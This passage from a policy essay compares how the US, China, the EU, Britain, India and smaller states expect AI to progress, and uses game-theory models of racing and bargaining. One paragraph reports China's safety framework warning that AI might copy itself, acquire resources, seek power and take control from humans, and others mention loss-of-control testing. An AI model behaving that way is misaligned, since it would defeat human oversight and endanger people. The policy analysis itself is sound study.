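The US record as a whole shows a belief in a race with very high stakes, but it does not establish a belief that superintelligence is near. Perhaps the strongest evidence against the second belief is the Action Plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including laboratories in China. The White House values these models because they could become global standards. That makes sense in a contest for users, but much less if the next few models could give their owner power over everyone else. Nearly all of these documents could have been written by an official who gave AGI by 2030 a 3% chance or by one who gave it 20%.

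### What Beijing plans for

China's government has published numerical targets for AI use. In *Opinions of the State Council*, the State Council (2025) launched the "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The council wants new-generation smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and society by 2035.

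The targets are less demanding than they look. The State Council does not explain what the percentages are a share of, and it counts phones, computers, cars, wearables and household appliances as smart devices. China could make much of the progress toward them as people replace old phones. Even at 90%, China might still use AI agents for very little of its work.

The US and Chinese plans, published a month apart, resemble each other at home more than abroad.

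| Subject | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China's AI Plus policy, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Global dominance in AI | An intelligent economy and society by 2035 |
| Adoption | A "try-first" culture in industry | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 |
| Jobs | AI complements workers; rapid retraining for those it displaces | AI creates jobs and fills labour shortages; training in AI skills |
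| Open models | Encourage them, partly for geostrategic value | Encourage them, including through course credit for students who contribute |
| Risks | Misuse, theft, and emerging or unforeseen dangers | Opaque models, false output and biased algorithms |
| Abroad | Export American AI to allies, tighten chip controls, counter Chinese influence | Help poorer countries build AI capacity, with the United Nations as the main forum |

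The State Council is as ambitious as the White House about AI's effects, predicting revolutionary leaps in productive forces and new ways of working and living, but it never mentions AGI. Later documents keep the same emphasis. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership issued recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan that call for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. A follow-up policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), calls for the government to select 1,000 firms as benchmarks for others. It also calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing and specialised models for every industrial sector.

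While China's planning ministries count smart devices, its safety officials have considered whether AI could escape human control. In September 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework doesn't bind companies and gives no date or probability, but it shows that a Chinese official can consider loss of control a serious possibility.

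Some Chinese laboratories openly aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and might be two, five or ten years away. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that the final goal was superintelligence. Neither man sets state policy, so their statements are evidence about their companies rather than the government. Both also have to attract researchers and investors, as American executives do.

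### Whether China is racing to AGI

Most of Beijing's published policy supports the view that it puts diffusion first. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney describes AI Plus as a directive to adopt AI in every sector. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Spending also seems to fit this view. Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for computing and AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft alone planned about $80 billion for a single year.

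Those who think China is racing reply that the State Council also asks for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model architectures, and a state with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it in a policy about farm machinery and elder care. They can also point to the government's 2017 development plan, which USSC notes aimed to make China a global AI leader by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English speakers often translate this as "AGI", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, so an argument about Chinese intentions can depend on how the phrase is translated.

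American chip controls make all this evidence harder to interpret. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If so, low spending on frontier models may reflect what Chinese companies can buy rather than what they or their government expect. A country that can't train the largest models has good reason to use smaller ones widely and release them openly, because this attracts users and outside developers. China's priorities might change quickly if it got the chips.

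Public evidence still suggests that Beijing's main priority is the diffusion of AI, with frontier research second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think the world is in a race to AGI as they define it. Their view would become hard to defend if the Chinese government concentrated scarce chips in one laboratory and stopped the country's best companies from publishing their models.

Even then, a policy of diffusion doesn't show that China expects AGI to be far off. Suppose Chinese planners expect American companies to build AGI in 2030 and Chinese companies to copy it within a year. If a year's lead brings only a year of extra profit, China can sensibly let the Americans pay for the research while it prepares its own economy to use the result. But if the leader can use that year to disable everyone else, as the dominance doctrine holds, the same policy is a disaster. AI Plus may therefore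 be better evidence of how much Beijing thinks a short lead is worth than of when it expects AGI.

### How each government reads the other

American leaders mostly assume that China will compete. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, according to the Khaleej Times. The White House is more careful in its Action Plan, where it seeks intelligence on foreign frontier projects, which suggests that it does not already know what they are for. It also asks for regular comparisons of how widely American and rival security services use AI, so it measures a rival by adoption as well as by its best model.

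Chinese leaders describe the United States as trying to keep AI for itself. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A Chinese official doesn't need a theory about AGI to find support for this view in the Action Plan. In his opening statement, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, and one heading is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Talks might be easier if the gap were hopeless, because the weaker side would have little to lose by accepting limits.

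These readings can affect policy even if they are wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. If they fear that a rival is about to gain the means to disarm them, they may attack first, even if the fear is unfounded. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks such means will probably never exist, because a first strike would have to find and destroy every nuclear weapon at once, the attacker could never rehearse it properly, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. This is a good argument, but leaders who haven't heard it or don't accept it may still fear being disarmed.

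The usual model of an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each of two states scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so a state's beliefs about its rival don't affect its best choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model because racing increases the chance of war and of losing control of AI, which would harm the winner too.

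Suppose these dangers halve the value of racing, to 2 for a state that races alone and 1 for each if both do. Each state now does best by matching its rival, which earns it 3 rather than 2 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. If *q* is the probability that the rival races, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 2 − *q*, so racing is better only when *q* is above one half. The payoffs are invented and serve only to rank the outcomes, so one half is not an estimate of the threshold for Washington or Beijing. But the more dangerous the race is for its winner, the more each state's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

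A state can join a race even when its own forecast of AI progress doesn't justify joining. Suppose State B can start a national programme to build advanced AI, at the same cost of 1 as before. It still gives rapid progress a probability of 0.05, so the programme is worth 0.5 to it and it would normally decline. But State B sees that State A is far more excited about AI. It thinks there is a 0.30 chance that State A, convinced that it is about to gain a decisive lead, will start to bully its neighbours, causing State B a loss of 4. If the programme would also prevent half of that loss, it is worth another 0.30 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6. The total of 1.1 exceeds the cost, so State B goes ahead.

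State A is then likely to conclude, wrongly, that State B has adopted a forecast like its own, because it knows that on technical grounds the programme is worth its cost only if the probability of rapid progress is above 0.10. State A may speed up in response. Better forecasting would not help much, because State B never changed its forecast. Reassurance might help. If State A could persuade State B that the chance of bullying was 0.20, the programme would be worth 0.9, less than its cost, and State B would drop it.

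Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make such misreadings more or less common. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous time, because governments have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions, and that a quick and transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger, because rivals under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Brundage's argument is stronger, because Kreps's depends on the race being transparent as well as fast, and a government that fears losing has a strong reason to hide its progress.

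The United States and China could be open with each other in more modest ways. When they agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them.

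## What the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and smaller states expect

Most governments have little say in how fast frontier AI advances, but they still have to budget for it, regulate it and decide whom to buy it from. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union (EU) law, has come closer than the US or Chinese government to announcing a date.

### The Commission's date

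In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), given at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she did not know how close machines that can reason were. She said some people expected them in five years and others disagreed. In February 2025 she told leaders in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, according to *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. Three months later she said "we" instead of "some". In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), which the business chamber EACCNY reposted, she said that the negotiators of the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that "we expect this to happen already next year".

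She was arguing for a more flexible budget, with more money left unallocated, rather than for an AI policy. The EU commits 90% of its budget in advance, and officials designed the current one in 2019 and 2020. Her first example of something they could not have planned for was AI, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. She also said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her advice is reasonable whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2040.

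The claim about AI was more than rhetoric, because the European Commission had made a similar one a month earlier in a planning document, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). Without giving a year, the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI, by which it means AI that handles highly complex and diverse tasks and matches human capabilities.

In November 2025, more than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). In their letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the statement unscientific. After a lengthy process, the Commission had disclosed that it relied on remarks by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists regarded these remarks as marketing. They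 also warned that the Commission was helping to inflate a speculative bubble and weakening its own ability to regulate the companies (The National, 2025). Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had more than 200 signatures within days.

The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. It said it had meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning required preparing for different scenarios. The Commission had thus replaced "we expect" with a weaker claim that almost nobody could dispute.

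The scientists were right that a regulator shouldn't take its forecast from the people it regulates, though forecasters with a commercial interest can still be accurate. Todd found that company leaders overestimated recent progress only slightly. Von der Leyen's forecast can't be scored, because she didn't say what AI would have to do to "approach" human reasoning. Her comparison with 2050 is also doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 as its median in spring 2026, for a demanding definition of AGI, so she may have been comparing an old forecast with a newer one that answered a different question.

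### What EU law and spending imply

By September 2026 the European Commission was treating the danger of AI as a separate question from its economic value. In her State of the Union address, von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from the previous year, when the Commission treated European AI as essential to future independence. Von der Leyen also warned that coming models would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale and that models able to help build their own successors were a growing danger. She wanted the industry to "pace the frontier", a phrase she took from its chief executives.

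Von der Leyen's measures were milder than her warnings. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that the steps she announced against hacking were partnerships and a meeting. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes the meeting as a discussion with the main frontier laboratories about how Europe can support their own efforts. The partnerships, with Canada, the UK and others, cover model evaluation, verification and early warning. For the economy, she promised initiatives in areas such as health, transport and farming. She later told an industry conference that the greatest obstacle would be how societies adapt, not the technology, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it is consistent with her warnings, since a government can expect AI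 capability to rise quickly and still expect hospitals to change slowly.

The EU's AI Act similarly separates rules for AI models from rules for their use. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but in 2026 the EU passed amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that postponed most of those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act therefore regulates what laboratories build before it regulates how most employers use it, which would suit a government that expected AI capabilities to advance faster than adoption.

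Lobbying offers a simpler explanation for the delay. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate. The duties for general-purpose models also show little about expectations unless the Commission enforces them. The Italian research centre CERNAI reports that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers fully. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says Brussels still has no credible answer to what it would do if a company could not show that its system remained under human control.

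EU spending suggests a longer contest than von der Leyen's 2025 forecast did. In April 2025 the Commission planned up to five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, about four times as many as the best existing EU sites. It hoped to mobilise €20 billion for them. By November 2026 it was planning seven, with about €30 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. But *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan as stalling. The budget is a little over €4 billion per site, and the total is far below what Microsoft alone planned to spend in a single year. On von der Leyen's schedule, AI would have approached human reasoning before the gigafactories could contribute anything.

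EU leaders seem to worry more about dependence on foreign suppliers than about how soon AI will advance. Before the leaders' first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, officials circulated a note on Europe's reliance on these suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Von der Leyen put the cost of "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more. She also reported that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and the leaders called for faster adoption.

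The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said there was no time to lose on AI, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Two weeks later, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). European leaders are next due to discuss AI on 5 February 2027, more than two months into that period.

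### Britain tests models but has no law for them

The United Kingdom has invested more visibly in monitoring frontier AI than in governing it. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests whether leading models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and studies whether people could lose control of the models.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won the election, but a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Ministers may no longer expect rapid progress, or they could equally have decided that a British law would achieve little against companies with American owners, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet. They may also fear losing access to unreleased models,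 which the AI Security Institute often relies on companies to provide voluntarily.

Britain's policy resembles State B's cheap preparation of staff, legal powers and technical expertise, but Britain lacks the legal powers. Its experts might recognise the danger in time and then have to wait for Parliament to act, which would make the preparation much less valuable.

The UK government's economic plans rest on an explicit argument about the pace of AI progress. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 presents investment in AI as an asymmetric bet. It argues that if progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's systems, and if progress continues, Britain will need a stake in the companies that lead it. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely progress is to continue, and the government's published scenarios for 2030 don't give one. The plan also calls for a twentyfold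 increase in public AI computing power by 2030.

### India plans for diffusion

India's documents are much more consistent. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. The mission buys access to AI processors and rents them to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. By late 2025 it had about 38,000 processors, well under half of what the European Commission wants in one gigafactory. This is enough to train useful models in Indian languages, but hardly enough to overtake the leading American laboratories.

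In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the Indian government decided against a separate AI law for now, preferring to apply existing laws. One of its guiding principles is innovation over restraint. In the Economic Survey for 2025–26, the finance ministry's economists recommend prioritizing applications and building small models for particular sectors rather than joining an expensive race for scale. Both positions suit a country that expects most of AI's value to come from its use over many years.

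The survey is unusual in assigning probabilities to its scenarios, though these are for the world economy in 2026. The economists put the probability of the worst one at 10–20%. In that scenario, financial, technological and geopolitical shocks reinforce each other, and they could come partly from a collapse of heavily indebted investment in AI infrastructure. India's economists were therefore worried that AI might not earn enough to repay its lenders, in contrast to von der Leyen's concern that it might advance faster than her budget could follow. A government can hold both concerns, since AI may advance quickly and still lose money for its investors.

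India subsidises domestic general-purpose models, so its policy aims partly at catching up as well as at diffusion. But neither its budget nor its rules would make much sense as preparation for superintelligence within a few years.

### Smaller states and the African Union

The Dutch government expects AI to matter a great deal but doesn't say when. In the international AI strategy it launched in July 2026, it calls AI a force "fundamentally reshaping the geopolitical landscape" and treats dependence on non-European providers as an economic and security vulnerability, according to DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*. It wants stronger European infrastructure and cooperation with like-minded countries. Both goals would make sense for a state that disliked relying on foreign suppliers, whatever it believed about AGI.

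The African Union's expectations about AI can be inferred mainly from the timetable in its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, which plans to build skills, data and infrastructure from 2025 to 2030 and to use AI in areas such as farming, health and education. The schedule is reasonable if AI will still need local engineers and trained teachers in 2030. If AI could do most cognitive work by then, much of the training would have prepared people for the wrong jobs.

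Poorer states may also have more to lose if progress is rapid. The Indian Express reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI finds the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer means to limit the damage. In the formula, poorer states' *L* is larger relative to what they can spend, so they should act at a lower probability than a rich state if they can find an effective policy they can afford.

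### Computing power and the limits of choice

In 2025, the United States had three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%, according to panel figures quoted by The Indian Express. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China produced 35, and those elsewhere produced 13. The computing figures are based on where clusters are located, not who owns them, and omit unidentified clusters. An American company's data centre in Norway would count towards the rest of the world's share, though Norway's government might have little say over what runs in it.

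A state with so small a share may treat the timeline as largely outside its control. Suppose State A has no frontier laboratory and only 2% of the world's computing power, and is considering whether to halt the training of powerful models at home. It still assigns rapid progress a probability of 0.40 and expects a loss of 20 if it happens, and the halt still costs 1. But the halt would now prevent perhaps 2% of the loss instead of half of it. The action threshold becomes 1/(0.02 × 20) = 2.5. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, State A should not halt training even if it is certain that rapid progress is coming.

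Even a halt by every country outside the United States and China would hardly help. If a common halt prevented 10% of the loss and each country gave up 1 by joining, the threshold would be 1/(0.10 × 20) = 0.5, still above State A's 0.40. These calculations crudely assume that a country's share of computing power equals the share of harm it can prevent. Frontier models need very large clusters, so a halt outside those two countries might prevent even less. But some states control something that everyone needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands far more influence than its computing power suggests.

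A state that can't affect the timeline still has good reason to forecast it. If a state spends 1 on protecting its hospitals, banks and power grid, and this prevents half of the loss wherever the dangerous model comes from, the threshold probability is 0.10, as before. State A should therefore spend the money, and State B, whose estimate is 0.05, should not. Von der Leyen's comparison with storms and floods fits this case, because a government can't prevent a flood by voting but needs to know how likely one is to decide how high to build a dyke.

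Concentration also makes access to AI a political matter. A country that rents its models from abroad can lose them through an export rule, a price increase or a company's decision to withhold its best system. The panel warns that such countries risk becoming consumers of AI with little influence over its standards or how well it fits their languages. Owning data centres only partly reduces that risk, since the owner still has to buy the chips from a few foreign suppliers. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to sustain its advantages in applied AI, though it doesn't need to win the scaling race.

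### Whether expectations decide who aligns and who builds

In Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026), Nagar and Eaves accept that interests and values impede global action on AI, but think people underrate another obstacle, disagreement about how fast and how far AI will change the world. They reportedly predict that governments that expect rapid change will align with a leading power, while those that expect slow change will build at home.

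Suppose State A can either build its own AI industry, which takes five years, or sign a pact that gives it a leading power's models and security tools within a month. Each option costs 1 and would prevent half of the loss once in place. As with the five-year treaty, the delay reduces the value of building at home to only 0.8 for State A, while the pact is worth almost 4. State B has time to build, but rapid progress gives it little reason to, since even immediate protection would be worth only 0.5 to it. It would build only if it expected enough ordinary benefits, such as jobs or models in its own language.

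The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, suggests how the pace of AI progress could affect Europe's chances. In one scenario, capabilities level off by late 2026, American investment dries up, and Europe builds on open models that run on cheap local hardware. In another, AI agents transform work, a few companies gain control, and Europe stalls amid internal divisions. METR's measurements contradict the plateau in the first scenario, but it still illustrates why a government that expects one might think it can catch up.

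The same expectation of rapid change can also be a reason to build. If whoever leads will soon dominate everyone else, a state that depends on the leader is very vulnerable. In the example, State A should sign the pact as long as it thinks the leader is less than about 75% likely to cut it off when rapid progress comes, because the pact's expected benefits then still outweigh its drawbacks. A government that thought a cutoff more likely than that would refuse, and a government that held the dominance doctrine would be the most suspicious. The choice therefore depends on how a government expects its ally to behave as well as how fast it expects AI to progress.

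| Government | Apparent expectation | Main response | Does the prediction fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Fast growth in capability, slower change in the economy | Builds computing capacity and invites foreign laboratories to talks | Poorly, since it does both |
| United Kingdom | Capability growing fast enough to need constant testing | Relies on American-owned companies for models, and expands public computing | In part |
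| India | Diffusion over many years | Funds domestic computing and models, with imported chips | Fairly well |
| Netherlands | Large effects, no stated pace | Seeks European infrastructure and like-minded partners | Impossible to tell |

The EU is the clearest case against the prediction. In April 2025 the Commission invited consortia to propose gigafactories, and six weeks later von der Leyen made her boldest forecast of rapid progress. In 2026 she said Europe could profit from AI without leading it and sought talks with foreign companies, but she also asked for €500 billion to reduce dependence on foreign technology. India fits the prediction best, but a large country with many engineers and many languages might well build AI at home whatever it expected. Britain fits only if dependence on American-owned companies counts as alignment with the United States.

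Many governments will probably avoid choosing between the United States and China. DWealth News suggests that India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Southeast Asian economies and African technology hubs may combine American chips, Chinese models, European regulatory expertise and their own computing. Attendance at diplomatic meetings is a poor guide to their loyalties. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* notes that dozens of countries sent representatives to a meeting on AI governance in Shanghai in July 2026. A government could have gone there to buy cheap models, please a trading partner or hear what China was offering.

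Policy may also shape the stated expectation. In its Action Plan, the Commission predicts a leap towards AGI immediately before it argues that Europe needs gigafactories. Officials who already wanted these data centres for the sake of independence or industry could use the forecast to argue that they were urgent.

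## How different expectations affect a negotiation

So far, each state has decided on its own whether a policy is worthwhile. But a limit on training powerful models may achieve little unless every country with a frontier laboratory accepts it, so a state that doubts the danger can block a limit that a more worried state wants. Depending on how their beliefs differ, there can be many deals that both states would accept, or none.

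### Disagreement about danger

Suppose the policy that State A wanted and State B declined now works only if both adopt it, at a cost of 1 each. State A, which gives rapid progress a probability of 0.40, still expects a benefit of 4, for a net gain of 3. State B, which gives it 0.05, expects a benefit of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. State B therefore refuses to sign, and State A can no longer get the benefit by acting alone.

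State A can compensate State B for joining. By their own estimates, State B gains if the compensation is worth more than 0.5, and State A gains if it is worth less than 3. If they settle on 1.75, each expects to gain 1.25, and neither has to persuade the other of anything. State A could offer money, chips, access to its models, lower tariffs or support in an unrelated dispute.

Whether a payment can work depends on the average of the two states' probabilities, not the gap between them. Together the states expect benefits of 10 times the sum of their probabilities, and they pay costs of 2. They therefore have something to share whenever their average probability is above 0.10, which is also the action threshold for a single state. States at 0.40 and 0.05 can make a deal because their average is 0.225, but states at 0.11 and 0.05 can't, even though they are closer together, because their average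 is only 0.08.

Governments have paid each other to settle much more bitter disputes. Fearon (1995) notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that princes often bought and sold land before the age of nationalism, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon thinks domestic politics has since made such trades harder. A government might find it just as hard to tell voters it was paying a rival to accept a safety rule the rival considered pointless.

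### Bluffing and cheating

State B has reason to exaggerate its doubts. If it claims to see no danger, it can ask for at least 1 instead of 0.5. A state that secretly shares State A's fears has even more reason to pretend, since State A would then compensate it for something it would have done anyway.

State A knows this. Suppose it can make only one offer, and State B may be either a sincere sceptic or a secret believer that would gain 3 without any payment. An offer of just over 0.5 succeeds in both cases and leaves State A with almost 2.5. Offering nothing succeeds only with a secret believer, but then leaves State A with 3. If State A thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that State B is sincere, it does better to offer nothing. If State B turns out to be sincere, the two states lose a deal that would have helped both. Fearon finds the same trade-off in crises between states,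 where a government that doesn't know how much its opponent will tolerate often demands enough to risk war.

States cannot solve this problem by talking, because a bluffer can say the same things as a sincere state. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. But the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if sending it is so risky or damaging to the sender that a less determined state might not send it. This is awkward for a government that wants to prove it isn't afraid of powerful AI, since the most convincing proof may be to keep training it.

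*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes competitors who disagree about how much safety costs, so that those who think it costs little see less need to invest in it. But it assumes that every competitor knows exactly what the others believe, so none of them can bluff.

Even if State B's scepticism is sincere, it has a motive to cheat once it has been paid. By secretly ignoring the rule, it saves a cost of 1 and loses a benefit it values at only 0.5. State A has no such motive, because it would lose a benefit of 4 to save 1. If State A pays 1.75 in advance and nobody can check whether State B complies, State A needs to be about 69% confident that it will for the deal to be worthwhile.

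State A can reduce this risk by paying later. Suppose it pays 1 only after inspectors have found no violation. State B then gains 0.5 by complying, while its expected gain from cheating is 1 multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. State B therefore complies if the inspectors would catch it more than half the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets states check whether others are complying, from enforcement, which penalizes violations. They think an agreement on AGI would need very strong enforcement, even against small violations, and they find few concrete proposals for it. Economic sanctions are the obvious starting point.

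### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A and B are instead competing for the advantages of having the most powerful AI, a prize worth 10. Each would spend 1 on racing, and each is 70% sure that it would win. Racing is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to each state, and neither will accept less than 6 to call off the race. Together they need at least 12 but have only 10 to divide, so no division satisfies both. A side payment doesn't help, because it only moves the shortfall from one state to the other.

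If State B agreed that State A had a 70% chance of winning, racing would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to State B. State A would demand 6 and State B would demand 2, leaving 2 to share, which is the amount the states save by not racing. A deal is possible as long as the states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 120%. If each state is 60% confident, the only possible deal is an even split.

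Two states can bargain more easily when they disagree about how dangerous AI is than when each is confident of winning the race to develop it. If they disagree about the danger, the state that fears AI more also values an agreement more, so it can compensate the other for accepting one. If both expect to win, both value an agreement less.

The racing example is a version of Fearon's bargaining model, in which two states can either divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war and won't accept less, so they can't agree.

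A shared fear of disaster can make a deal possible even when both states are overconfident. Suppose both think a race has a one-in-seven chance of ending in a loss of control that destroys the prize. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 6/7 × 10 − 1 = 5 to each, so they can split the prize evenly. If only State A believes in this risk, it demands 5 and State B demands 6. The deal still fails because the demands exceed the prize of 10.

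To reach a deal, the states also need a prize they can divide. Under the dominance doctrine, the prize is being the only state with superintelligence, which two states can't share. Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible, because states can usually link them to other issues or take turns. Rivals in an AI race could share revenue or build the system together. But a winner that no longer fears its rival may not keep a promise to share.

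Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that it contributes even more than private information to the risk of war before one state builds superintelligence. It also affects the dominance doctrine's plan to win first and share the benefits afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that the United States offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference once an American victory is clear. The two governments would by then agree about who was winning, so they should be able to agree on how to divide the benefits, but China would have to trust a promise from a country strong enough to break it.

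### Why the disagreement persists

The two states cannot both have a 70% chance of winning the same race. Fearon considers three reasons why governments might hold such incompatible estimates. Patriotism may distort their judgment, the question may be so complicated that analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts, or each side may know things that the other doesn't. Fearon regards only the last as consistent with full rationality, because he holds that rational people with the same information should reach the same probability.

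Before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, for example, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected Russia's mistake just by announcing that its army was good, since Russia had no reason to believe it. A government with a secret AI system would have a similar problem. It could prove what the system can do by demonstrating it, but the rival might then learn what to copy or attack.

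In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about such disagreements. It concerns two rational people who start with the same prior probabilities and then receive different evidence. If their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. The two people need not share their evidence, because each can learn from the other's estimate that the other has seen something important.

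If governments keep disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false. They may have different priors, they may not be fully rational, or their real estimates may not be common knowledge. The last is likely in diplomacy, where governments have many reasons to misstate what they believe. But it is probably not the whole explanation, since the superforecasters and AI specialists who couldn't settle their differences in months of discussion had no national secrets to protect. Governments might still disagree widely even if they were completely open with each other.

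The cause of a disagreement affects what negotiators should do about it. If State B is sceptical because it hasn't seen State A's test results, State A can share them. If State B has seen the results and still puts the danger at 0.05, more briefings are unlikely to help much, and a payment is more promising.

Aumann's theorem also makes it harder to explain a failed deal by saying both sides expected to win. State B would refuse an even split only if it thought its chance of winning was above 60%, or if it was bluffing to get a better offer. After a refusal, a rational State A would have to ask what State B knew, and might lower its estimate of its own chances. Fearon cites Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose, who apply the theorem to war and conclude that rational states can't agree to disagree about who would win. Mutual optimism can survive more easily if each government dismisses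 the other's confidence as a bluff or foolishness.

Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) adds that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises with the same amount of uncertainty may end differently, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Likewise, secret information and incompatible expectations of winning can make an AI negotiation fail, but finding both in a failed negotiation doesn't prove they caused the failure.

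### When nobody knows where the danger begins

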